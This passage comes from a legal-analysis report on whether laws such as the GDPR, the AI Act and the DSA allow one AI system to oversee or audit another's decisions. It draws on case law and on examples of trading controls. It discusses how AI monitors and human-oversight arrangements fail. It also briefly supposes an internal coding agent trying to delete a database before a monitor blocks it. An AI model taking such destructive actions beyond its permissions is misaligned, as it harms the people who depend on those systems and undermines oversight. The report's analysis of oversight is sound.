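|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People the deployer assigns, while a high-risk system is in use | Competence, training, authority and support; power to override and stop | No explicit rule | Not as overseer | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
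| GDPR, Article 22 | Usually someone at the organisation, on request, after a significant automated decision | Authority and competence to change the decision, according to official guidelines | Yes | For the first decision, under three exceptions | In force |
| DSA, Article 20(6) | Qualified staff, when a user complains about moderation | "Appropriately qualified", without further detail | Yes | No, but lawyers dispute whether a person must see each complaint | In force |
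| EU Platform Work Directive | A person, before a platform suspends or closes a worker's account | Competence, training, power to override, protection from dismissal | Yes | Not for these decisions | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Someone at the organisation, on request, after a significant automated decision | Involvement must be "meaningful" | Yes | For the first decision, with limits on sensitive data | In force |
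| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | A human reviewer on appeal, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Ability to interpret the output, and authority to change the decision | Yes | For the first decision | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 |
| Health-insurance laws in California, Texas and Arizona | A clinician, before an insurer refuses care on medical grounds | A professional licence; in Arizona, independent judgment | Yes, but Texas restricts it | Not for refusals | In force |

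### When adding a person changes which rules apply

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

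If a lender's AI system refuses a loan and a second AI system from another company checks the refusal and agrees, the decision is still solely automated, however accurate the second system is, so Article 22 still applies. It no longer applies if a loan officer studies the file and has the power to change the result.

Laws that cover only fully automated decisions give organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) discusses the risk that people will rubber-stamp the software's decisions, and quotes guidelines in which European data protection authorities require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The EU's Court of Justice has made avoidance harder by treating a credit score as an automated decision in itself when lenders rely heavily on it. By the same reasoning,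 an AI monitor's verdict might count as an automated decision if officials routinely close files because of it.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

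The Act allows more automation than the GDPR. An organisation may generally make significant decisions by software alone if it informs the people affected, lets them respond and contest the decision, and provides human intervention when they ask. A British applicant may therefore deal with a person only if they ask, after the decision has been made. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

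California's privacy regulations, which cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare, contain the most precise test of human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter with one hour to approve 300 automated rejections has 12 seconds for each, which is too little to analyse an application. The employer would have to treat these rejections as automated and, in general, let applicants opt out. Instead of offering an opt-out, it could let them appeal to a reviewer with the power to overturn the decision, but that reviewer must be a human, not an AI system.

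None of these tests depends on whether the review reduces errors. A loan officer who read every file carefully would pass all of them even if she reversed more right decisions than wrong ones, while an AI reviewer that halved the number of errors would fail.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed moving away from Article 22's general ban, according to AK Europa. In March 2026, the digital-rights group EDRi found that a draft compromise between the member states appeared to leave this change out (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The existing Article 22 applies until those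 negotiations lead to a new law.

### What overseers must be able to do under the AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk based on their intended purpose, and it lists purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. A provider therefore can't avoid regulation by adding a human reviewer. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement can affect the classification only by helping to show that the system performs a minor task, such as preparing a file. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

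These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties were delayed partly because Europe's standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that would help companies comply. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management.

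Providers will have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

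Awareness of over-reliance is the weakest of these requirements because, as with the warnings about AI error described earlier, people may know that a system makes mistakes without being able to spot them. The power to reverse a decision also does little to help an overseer who cannot tell which decisions are wrong.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, so a second AI system that finds the same match cannot replace either person. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law treats two checks as disproportionate.

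Laux found that the draft Act did not specify whether AI could assist human overseers. Laux thought such help might be necessary, because complex systems are hard to audit and some of the tools for explaining them may count as AI. But the overseers' powers to override and stop a system suggested that people must have the final authority. The European Parliament had wanted to tell overseers not to interfere if doing so would increase the risks or make the system perform worse. The final text has no such exception.

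Laux compares this with aviation, where some manufacturers let the automated flight system override the pilot and others let the pilot override the system. The first design is harder to reconcile with Article 14. The same distinction would matter for AI overseers. A deployer could probably let an AI monitor block another system's decision, as long as a person could overrule the monitor. The deployer would find it harder to justify a monitor that blocked the person.

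The Commission's draft guidelines treat several AI systems as a single system when determining whether they are high-risk, if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This includes AI agents that work together. The benefits agency's monitor, which clears refusals before the agency closes the file, would therefore probably belong to the same high-risk system as the AI that refuses the claims. The agency could not present the monitor as its human oversight, and its staff would need to understand both parts and be able to overrule them.

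The agency would also have to keep the combined system's automatic logs for at least six months. Depending on what they recorded, the logs might show that the monitor never checked when the hotel worker had earned the money. A separate tool that produced only annual statistics on refusals could fall outside the high-risk rules because it would not influence any individual case.

Deployers still have little guidance on what good oversight looks like in practice. The European Commission's non-binding draft guidance covers only which systems are high-risk and leaves the requirements for those systems to later guidelines (see its chapter on general principles). Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has written its own guideline on Article 14.

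### Decisions that only people may make

The Platform Work Directive, which covers platforms such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any equally harmful decision. Workers are entitled to an explanation and to a contact person they can discuss the facts with. They can also request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

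The directive protects overseers from dismissal and other retaliation for doing their job. Without this protection, even a trained reviewer who knows that an algorithm is wrong may still approve its decision to keep a manager happy. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers, and they must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If they find a high risk of discrimination, they must take steps such as changing the system or stopping its use. In Australia's robo-debt scheme, by contrast, successful appeals corrected individual debts while the system kept producing new ones.

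Some US states allow only clinicians to deny medical care. In California, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide that a treatment is not medically necessary, and that person must consider the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. In Arizona, an insurer's medical director must individually review each denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent judgment, and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly", but allows them for administrative support and fraud detection.

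If an AI system drafts a denial and a doctor signs it, Arizona's rule would require the doctor to have reached an independent judgment. In Texas, the insurer would also have to show that the draft was not part of the decision, which could be difficult if the doctor changed nothing.

These laws restrict refusals much more than approvals. An insurer in California could probably let one AI system reverse a denial proposed by another, because the patient would then get the treatment, but it could not let the second system confirm the denial. An AI overseer that can only decide in the affected person's favour therefore faces fewer legal obstacles than one that can also decide against them.

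This arrangement would leave the hardest cases to people, who may handle them badly. A doctor who sees only denials that two AI systems have recommended may be reluctant to disagree, like the Greek teachers faced with harsh AI marks.

### Who must decide a complaint about moderation

Under Article 20 of the DSA, users of all but the smallest online platforms can complain free of charge when a platform removes a post, suspends an account or refuses to act on something they reported. Article 20(6) requires suitably qualified staff to supervise decisions on these complaints, and bars platforms from making them "solely on the basis of automated means". Of these laws, the DSA comes closest to banning AI-only review of AI decisions.

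Lawyers disagree about whether a person has to look at every complaint. In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that staff may supervise the complaint system as a whole. They note that "supervision" can be general, and that Recital 58, in the DSA's explanatory introduction, requires human review of complaint-handling "systems" and does not mention reviewing each complaint.

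The opposing argument is that Article 20(6) refers to "decisions", and a recital can help interpret an article but cannot replace it. If software rejects a complaint that nobody reads, the decision looks solely automated, even if an expert checks a sample at the end of the month. Griffin and Stallman's reading gets some support from the EU's Copyright Directive, which expressly makes decisions to block or remove uploads subject to human review. Legislators could have used the same words in the DSA but chose vaguer ones. On balance, the text of Article 20(6) fits the stricter reading slightly better but does not rule out the other.

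Griffin and Stallman also consider individual review impractical, citing a three-month period in which YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments. However, users may complain about far fewer items than YouTube removes. If they complained about 1% of the removed comments, YouTube would receive 11.6 million complaints. At two minutes each, these would take about 387,000 hours to review, or roughly 770 full-time reviewers over the three months. That is expensive, but not obviously impossible for a company of YouTube's size. At ten minutes each, YouTube would need about 3,800 reviewers, and more if the complaint rate were higher.

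Their stronger argument is that individual review may not achieve much. Moderators work quickly, often for low pay, and tend to defer to the software. Griffin and Stallman doubt that having a badly treated worker glance at someone's post serves that person's dignity. Reviewers also disagree. After Meta's automated systems flagged a video of a Pakistani politician's speech 45 times in 2023, two human reviewers reached opposite conclusions about whether it broke the rules, and the company had to ask its policy experts.

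Griffin and Stallman would have policy experts review representative samples of decisions and use the results to improve the software. They would generally keep a human customer-service representative for people who lose their whole account. This division resembles Meta's announced policy on appeals.

### A removed post and a rejected appeal

Suppose a knife-maker in Belgium posts a photo of a bread knife on a large social network. An AI moderator removes the post as an advertisement for a weapon. The knife-maker complains that the knife is a kitchen tool, but a second AI system uses the same definition of a weapon and rejects the complaint within seconds.

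If no staff supervise the second system, the platform breaches Article 20(6) of the DSA on either reading. Suppose instead that the system rejects 600,000 complaints a month, 60,000 of them wrongly, and the platform's experts examine a random sample of 600 rejections. At two minutes each, the review takes 20 hours. The experts would expect to find about 60 wrong rejections. If six of those concerned kitchen tools, they could correct the definition and rerun the old complaints, which might restore about 6,000 posts, including the knife-maker's.

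Griffin and Stallman would probably accept this sampling arrangement if the experts were properly qualified. It would still be unlawful on the stricter reading, because no person took part in deciding the knife-maker's complaint. To comply, the platform might hire about 120 full-time reviewers to spend two minutes on each rejection. That would guarantee the knife-maker a human review, but a hurried reviewer who trusted the software could still reject the bread knife. Sampling would help the knife-maker only if the experts found the fault and the platform reconsidered earlier complaints.

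Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on how much the decision affects the knife-maker. Losing one post probably isn't significant enough. Article 22 might well apply if the platform closed the account through which the knife-maker sells most of the knives. The platform could then argue that automated moderation is necessary for its contract with users, but it would have to let the knife-maker reach a person. It could still have an AI system review the case first, because the GDPR does not forbid that.

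The AI Act has the most detailed rules on what a human overseer must be able to do, but they would not apply to the knife-maker's case, even after December 2027. The Act's list of purposes is exhaustive and does not include content moderation.

A courier on a delivery app would have more protection, because the Platform Work Directive requires a person to make the original decision to suspend an account. If the same two AI systems suspended the courier's account, the suspension would breach the directive even before any appeal.

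### AI tools for reviewers, and work no person has to review

Except for Texas's limits on insurance decisions, these laws give organisations considerable freedom to give reviewers AI tools. A tool could find the relevant rule, translate a complaint or show that a benefits system had divided a year's earnings by twelve. Article 26 of the AI Act lets deployers organise their own resources for oversight, and its requirement to support overseers could cover such tools. The reviewer must still be able to reach a different conclusion and act on it.

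An AI tool meant to help a reviewer can end up replacing the reviewer's judgement without any change in the formal procedure. If the tool summarises a loan application and recommends refusal, a reviewer who reads only the summary depends on the tool to have included everything important. Under California's test, the reviewer must also analyse other relevant information. An organisation could meet this requirement more convincingly by giving reviewers the original documents and asking for their own view before they see the recommendation. The fact-checking study described earlier gives some support to this approach.

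Reviewers may also hand their work to AI without telling anyone. *AI’s human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that several OpenAI contractors hired to grade answers from its models lost that work for using AI to do it. They were not reviewing decisions under any of the laws in the table, but a benefits officer could do the same, and the file would still carry a human signature. To show that a person really reviewed a case, an organisation needs a record of what that person read and why they agreed or disagreed with the automated decision.

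These laws do not require such a record when a developer's AI monitor checks an internal coding agent. If the agent tries to delete a database and the monitor blocks it, nobody loses a loan, a job or medical treatment, so the company can let the monitor decide alone. The laws would apply if the company used an internal agent to reject job applicants, because they depend on how a decision affects people, not on who owns the agent.

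These laws also largely don't cover AI grading during training. Article 14 of the AI Act covers oversight of high-risk systems while they are in use. Laux argued that it should also extend to design and development, so that developers would have to fill gaps that deployers could not. Under the final wording, a company can let an AI judge score millions of training answers without human review, although a provider of a high-risk system still has to meet the Act's other requirements.

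The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closer to regulating a developer's internal monitoring. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies that follow the code must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm). They must also provide the staff, money, information and computing power for this work. A company could therefore make an executive responsible for its monitoring and still have an AI system read every session.

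This freedom is arguably reasonable when a mistake affects only the developer, but less so when an agent can act outside the company. Suppose the monitor lets an agent overload a dental practice's booking system, and patients miss their appointments. The practice may be able to sue for damages, but none of these laws entitles it to have a person review why the monitor let the agent continue, because it received no decision it could appeal.

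## How courts judge automated decisions and the people behind them

No court appears to have ruled on whether one AI system's review of another's decision can satisfy a legal requirement for review. Courts have ruled on closely related questions, such as whether a person who approved an automated decision actually reviewed it, and whether people harmed by the decision could challenge it. Nearly all of these cases concern software that makes decisions about people, some of it much simpler than today's AI, so applying them to an AI overseer takes some inference.

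### Review "by non-automated means"

The nearest ruling is *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the screening of airline passengers. Under an EU directive, each country has a unit that uses software to compare passengers' data with police databases and with preset criteria for spotting possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights association challenged the national law implementing the directive. The CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

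Staff in the unit must individually review every match "by non-automated means" before they pass it on, to exclude innocent people and discriminatory results. They need clear criteria for these reviews and must document them. If their result differs from the software's, the authorities that receive the match must prefer the staff's result.

A second AI system could not do this review, even if it removed more false matches than staff do. But the court was applying the wording of one directive to software with a record of errors. According to the press summary of the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the software had produced a "fairly substantial number" of false matches in 2018 and 2019, so the suitability of the whole system depended on the non-automated check.

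The court also barred self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human intervention or review. People might be unable to tell why such a system had flagged a passenger, which would make the staff's review pointless and could leave the passenger without an effective remedy in court. An AI reviewer that used fixed criteria and gave accurate reasons would avoid part of this objection, but it would still be automated.

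In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer tried to hold the tax office to a computer-generated letter that seemed to waive interest on a debt. Most of the judges held that the letter did not record a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. By that reasoning, an AI reviewer's dismissal of an appeal might have no legal effect in Australia unless a statute treats the AI's output as a decision, as some statutes do. The dissenting judge thought the law should adapt to automation.

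### Which step was the decision

When several programs and people handle a case in turn, those responsible for each step can say that the decision was made at another. The CJEU dealt with such a chain in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data, and it gave her a score and a rough outline of its method. It withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

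The CJEU held that the score was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that applicants would otherwise face a gap in protection, because the agency would have no duty to explain how it had calculated the score, and the lender might have that duty without knowing how the score was calculated.

The same gap could arise with an AI overseer. Suppose a lender buys a monitor from an outside company, and its staff refuse every loan the monitor flags. The staff can tell an applicant that the monitor flagged the loan, but not why. If the flag counts as the decision, the outside company running the monitor might owe the applicant an explanation.

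The result would depend on what staff did in practice. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the CJEU relied on the German court's account of the facts, in which a low score almost always led to a refusal. A lender whose staff overruled the monitor half the time would have a much better argument that people made the decisions.

The ruling also requires a national law that authorises automated decisions to include technical measures to reduce errors and the usual Article 22 safeguards, including human intervention. An AI auditor could be one of the technical measures, but the court listed human intervention as a separate requirement, so even a better auditor would not replace it.

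### Whether the person did any work

Some companies put a person at the end of an automated process. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued three linked judgments on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, and one examined what such people had done when Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the procedure that Uber defended. Software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and then two members of a risk team made the final decision under protocols that required them to consider other facts as well.

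Uber could not show how the review team had influenced the outcome for three of the drivers, and nobody had contacted them or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team, based in Kraków, had spoken to before deciding whether to close their accounts permanently. The court concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by Fountain Court (2023), a barristers' chambers whose member Jacob Turner had advised the drivers' side. It therefore found that the decisions were solely automated and that Uber had broken Article 22.

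The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver in person before closing the account, which made it plausible that someone had really considered the case.

The test is whether the organisation can prove that a person examined the case and could have changed the result. Figures on how often reviewers overrule the software help, but they can mislead. If 1 in 100 of the software's accusations against drivers is wrong, a perfect reviewer has about a 60% chance of clearing nobody in 50 cases (0.99⁵⁰), the same result as a reviewer who approves every accusation. An interview or a written analysis of the evidence is better proof.

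Real human involvement can also deprive the affected person of the right to an explanation. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the three judgments, mainly criticizes the court for limiting this GDPR right to solely automated decisions. The driver who got an interview therefore had no such right, even though software had raised the suspicion. Metikoš prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation although the decision was not fully automated. If the Dutch reading prevails, an agency that puts an official above two AI systems may owe claimants less explanation than one that uses the two systems alone.

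In October 2023, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with a ruling on transparency in its dispute with drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended accounts for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently deactivated them for low customer ratings. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human review. A collective claim, set out in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, alleges that Uber also breaks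 Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and assigns rides.

Human review can also come too late. HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* reports a ruling by Australia's employment tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, on a courier named Ayyub. The Commission found that no human took part in any decision until after Uber Eats had issued a preliminary deactivation notice. Customers and merchants had given Ayyub 20 negative ratings in his last 100 rated trips, nine of them without explanation. Only 7.2% of deliveries received a rating, so 100 rated trips represent about 1,390 deliveries, and the 20 negative ratings concerned about 1.4% of them. An AI auditor could have confirmed that Uber Eats had counted the ratings correctly, but it could not have found out why nine people pressed thumbs-down, because that required someone to ask the courier.

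### What an official must know before signing

In May 2026, a federal judge in New York, Colleen McMahon, ruled that the US government had unlawfully cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants. A government employee had used ChatGPT to find grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The employee testified that the prompts did not define "DEI" and that he did not know what ChatGPT took it to mean, according to the Miami Herald. McMahon permanently blocked the government from enforcing the cancellations.

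The ruling is weaker evidence about AI than this story suggests. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) lists the grounds as lack of statutory authority, free speech and equal protection, and the cancellations could have failed on all three even if people had read every application. The law firm Sidley still reads the opinion as a warning about nominal oversight, because the judge repeatedly noted the apparent lack of human review and of any understanding of how ChatGPT had produced its answers.

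An older rule in English law addresses this more directly. In a 1976 case, Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary had ordered the council in Tameside, near Manchester, to go ahead with a plan to replace its grammar schools. He believed it was too late for the council to select pupils for those schools, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him because he had never established whether the council could manage without the teachers.

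In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026) argues that the Tameside duty of inquiry covers officials who rely on AI. If a recommendation strongly influences a decision, the official should check whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as looking into the facts of the case. This would matter most for decisions with meaningful human involvement, because the UK's special safeguards for automated decisions don't apply to them.

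The duty is not demanding, however. Courts let the authority choose its inquiries and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Samiul Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because the more an official depends on a system, the more important information about its reliability becomes. On this view, which no court has yet confirmed, an official who relied on an AI auditor would need to know something about the auditor's own failures.

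### Whether people can contest the result

Human involvement is of limited use to someone who cannot find out what went wrong. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. The CJEU held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* calls this a right to a genuine explanation of the logic and results.

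To satisfy the CJEU, the company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. Handing over a formula would not be enough, because most people could not follow it. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the alleged secrets to the court or regulator, which weighs them against the customer's rights.

Such an explanation could have helped the hotel worker whose benefits claim failed because the agency divided a summer's earnings by twelve. Suppose the income limit is $1,800 a month. If the agency had written "you would have qualified if you had earned less than $21,600 last year", the worker could have seen that it had counted summer wages against a January claim. The worker could not have learned this from a letter that said only "an independent AI audit confirmed this decision".

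In the United States, courts decide similar disputes under due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Houston's school district used a private company's software to estimate how much each teacher improved pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. The company kept its method secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the due process claim go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district did not check the scores either. Correcting one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores, which discouraged corrections.

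The district settled before any final ruling and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify. An AI auditor with access to the code might have found errors in the scores, but it might not have met the judge's concern, because the teachers would have had to trust a second program they could not check. An expert they chose themselves, with the same access, would have served them better.

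*State v. Loomis* (2016) shows that a court may allow the use of an automated risk score without requiring full disclosure of how it was calculated. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him a high risk to the community. Loomis objected that the company would not disclose how the program weighed its factors. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence, noting that he could check the answers and public records used to produce the score.

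But the court ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required that judges receive written warnings that, among other things, the method is secret, the program identifies high-risk groups rather than particular high-risk individuals, and some studies suggest it may rate minority offenders as riskier than it should. The first limit resembles the SCHUFA test, since both depend on how much weight a person gives to a score. But judges can easily say that a score was only one factor, and research on warnings about AI errors suggests that the written warnings may not help them recognise a wrong score.

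Courts can sometimes avoid these difficulties by deciding the case afresh. Zußner (2026), in *Case 1*, considers how Austrian law would treat an algorithm that blocks a payment someone is legally entitled to. The block would count as a formal refusal, and an administrative court hearing an appeal would make its own findings of fact. The court could work out the hotel worker's January income from wage slips without understanding either AI system, though this protects only people who appeal.

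### Whether the authority can justify the system

In the Netherlands, campaigners challenged an entire system in court. The government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) linked data from many public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators. In 2020, the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. SyRI was too opaque for anyone to verify whether the intrusion was justified, or whether the system discriminated against people in the poorer neighbourhoods where the government had used it.

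A SyRI report did not by itself stop anyone's benefits, since officials had to investigate first. The court still found that being flagged significantly affected a person's private life, and the state did not appeal. So a government cannot necessarily defend an AI overseer by saying it only raises alerts. If the alerts concern people, the government may have to disclose enough for outsiders to test them.

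Australia's robo-debt scheme calculated debts by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights, the same mistake as in the hotel worker's case. In 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not establish the debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato. In the class action *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement and described the scheme as a massive failure of public administration. Because the government conceded one case and settled the other, neither led to a full trial of what officials had known.

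A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, investigated that instead. Its 2023 report found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and that it consider creating a body to audit such systems. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

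Like the benefits agency's monitor, an AI auditor that only checked the calculations would have cleared robo-debt. Even one that compared the rule with the statute would have helped only if someone had been obliged to act on its findings, because lawyers had already told officials that the two conflicted.

New Zealand's Court of Appeal has also considered an automated government system that produced inaccurate criminal history reports. NBR's *Appeal Court ruling a warning to Govt on AI use, lawyer says* quotes a lawyer who takes the ruling to mean that people can challenge AI-driven government decisions in court.

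### What vendors and insurers may have to answer for

The American lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* tests who is liable when companies let software do work that people used to do. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's hiring software screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday argued that employers made the decisions. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, since its software allegedly took part in rejecting candidates. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

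*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* concerns elderly patients whose insurer stopped paying for their care. Their families allege that the company relied on a program called nH Predict instead of doctors' judgment. The company says the program does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but kept those for breach of contract, because the insurance documents said clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

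Both rulings let claims proceed without deciding whether using the software broke any law, but they suggest two risks for anyone who uses or sells an AI overseer. A vendor whose monitor can reject people may struggle to argue that only its customer makes decisions. An organisation that promises human review may be liable for breaking that promise, even if no statute requires a human reviewer and the AI does the job better.

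### A benefits agency with an AI auditor

These tests can be applied to a hypothetical version of the benefits agency. One AI system assesses about 11,500 claims a week. A second AI system, from another company, audits every assessment by comparing it with the income on file. The agency has tested the auditor with planted errors, but none involved seasonal earnings. Claimants receive a letter with the result and a statement that an independent audit confirmed it. Every Friday an official reads and signs a two-page report on the numbers of claims, refusals and disagreements between the systems. The official can suspend both systems but never opens a file.

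No court has judged an arrangement like this, so every result in the table is an inference. The tests also come from different legal systems, and no real agency would face all of them.

| Test | Source | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Does a person make the decision? | SCHUFA | Fails. The agency acts on the systems' output in every case. |
| Did a person really consider the case? | Uber | Fails. The official sees only totals. |
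| Did someone review the case by non-automated means? | *Ligue des droits humains* | Fails, if a statute requires this. |
| Are there technical measures to reduce errors? | SCHUFA | Passes, if the auditor catches enough errors. |
| Did the official make reasonable inquiries? | Tameside | Probably passes, because the agency tested the auditor. |
| Can claimants understand and contest the result? | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Houston | Fails. The letter does not explain the calculation. |
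| Can outsiders verify the system? | SyRI | Fails, unless the agency discloses how both systems work. |
| Does the law permit the rule that the system applies? | Robo-debt | Fails, if the law counts income in the month when people earn it. |

The signature contributes almost nothing. If the official spent an hour on the report, that would be about a third of a second per claim, and the money would already have been paid or withheld. Chambers notes that a person must be able to influence a decision before it takes effect. The official does have the power to suspend the systems, but this is closer to a power over the whole programme than a review of any individual claim.

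The arrangement would probably satisfy Tameside, but that is not much comfort either. A court could find that the official had asked sensible questions about the auditor even though the agency's test missed the fault that harms the hotel worker. The duty requires officials to make rational inquiries, but those inquiries need not be good enough to find every serious mistake.

If the arrangement failed the SCHUFA and Uber tests, its decisions would count as automated under EU law. They could still be lawful, but the agency would need a law that authorises them and provides safeguards, including a person who steps in on request. Suppose the systems refuse 2,300 claims a week. If officials spent ten minutes on each refusal before it took effect, the work would take about 380 hours, or ten full-time staff. If instead one refused claimant in ten asked for a person, and each request took half an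 hour, three staff could handle them. The hotel worker could then get a proper hearing if the letter gave some reason to ask for one and the official handling the case had the power to reject the averaging rule.

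## Where regulators accept machines supervising machines

An official who signs a weekly report on two AI systems would fail most of the tests that courts have applied to human review. Securities regulators, however, accept arrangements in which nobody reviews individual decisions, and in some respects they require them. Trading firms use software to choose and place orders, and other software checks those orders before or just after they reach the market. Most of these checks are fixed limits, not AI, so they are a precedent for AI overseeing AI only by analogy. But they show which conditions regulators impose when they let a machine act before a person has reviewed its decision.

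### What the EU requires of trading firms

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets detailed technical standards for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Before using a new trading program, a firm must test it away from the live market and limit what it may trade, at what prices and in what amounts. Someone designated by senior management must then approve it. Programs that only suggest trades for people to carry out by hand are exempt from the testing requirements, so the tests in effect replace the person who would otherwise see each order.

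Once the program is trading, several controls apply.

| Control | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade controls | Block orders that exceed limits on price, value, size or number of messages | Set the limits and authorise any exception |
| Execution throttle | Disables the trading system after a set number of repeated executions | Decide whether to turn it back on |
| Real-time monitoring | Sends an alert within five seconds of a problem | Respond, and withdraw from the market if necessary |
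| Kill function | Cancels any or all unexecuted orders at once | Decide when to use it |
| Surveillance for market manipulation | Flags suspicious trading, usually by the start of the next trading day | Investigate, and report to the authorities if necessary |

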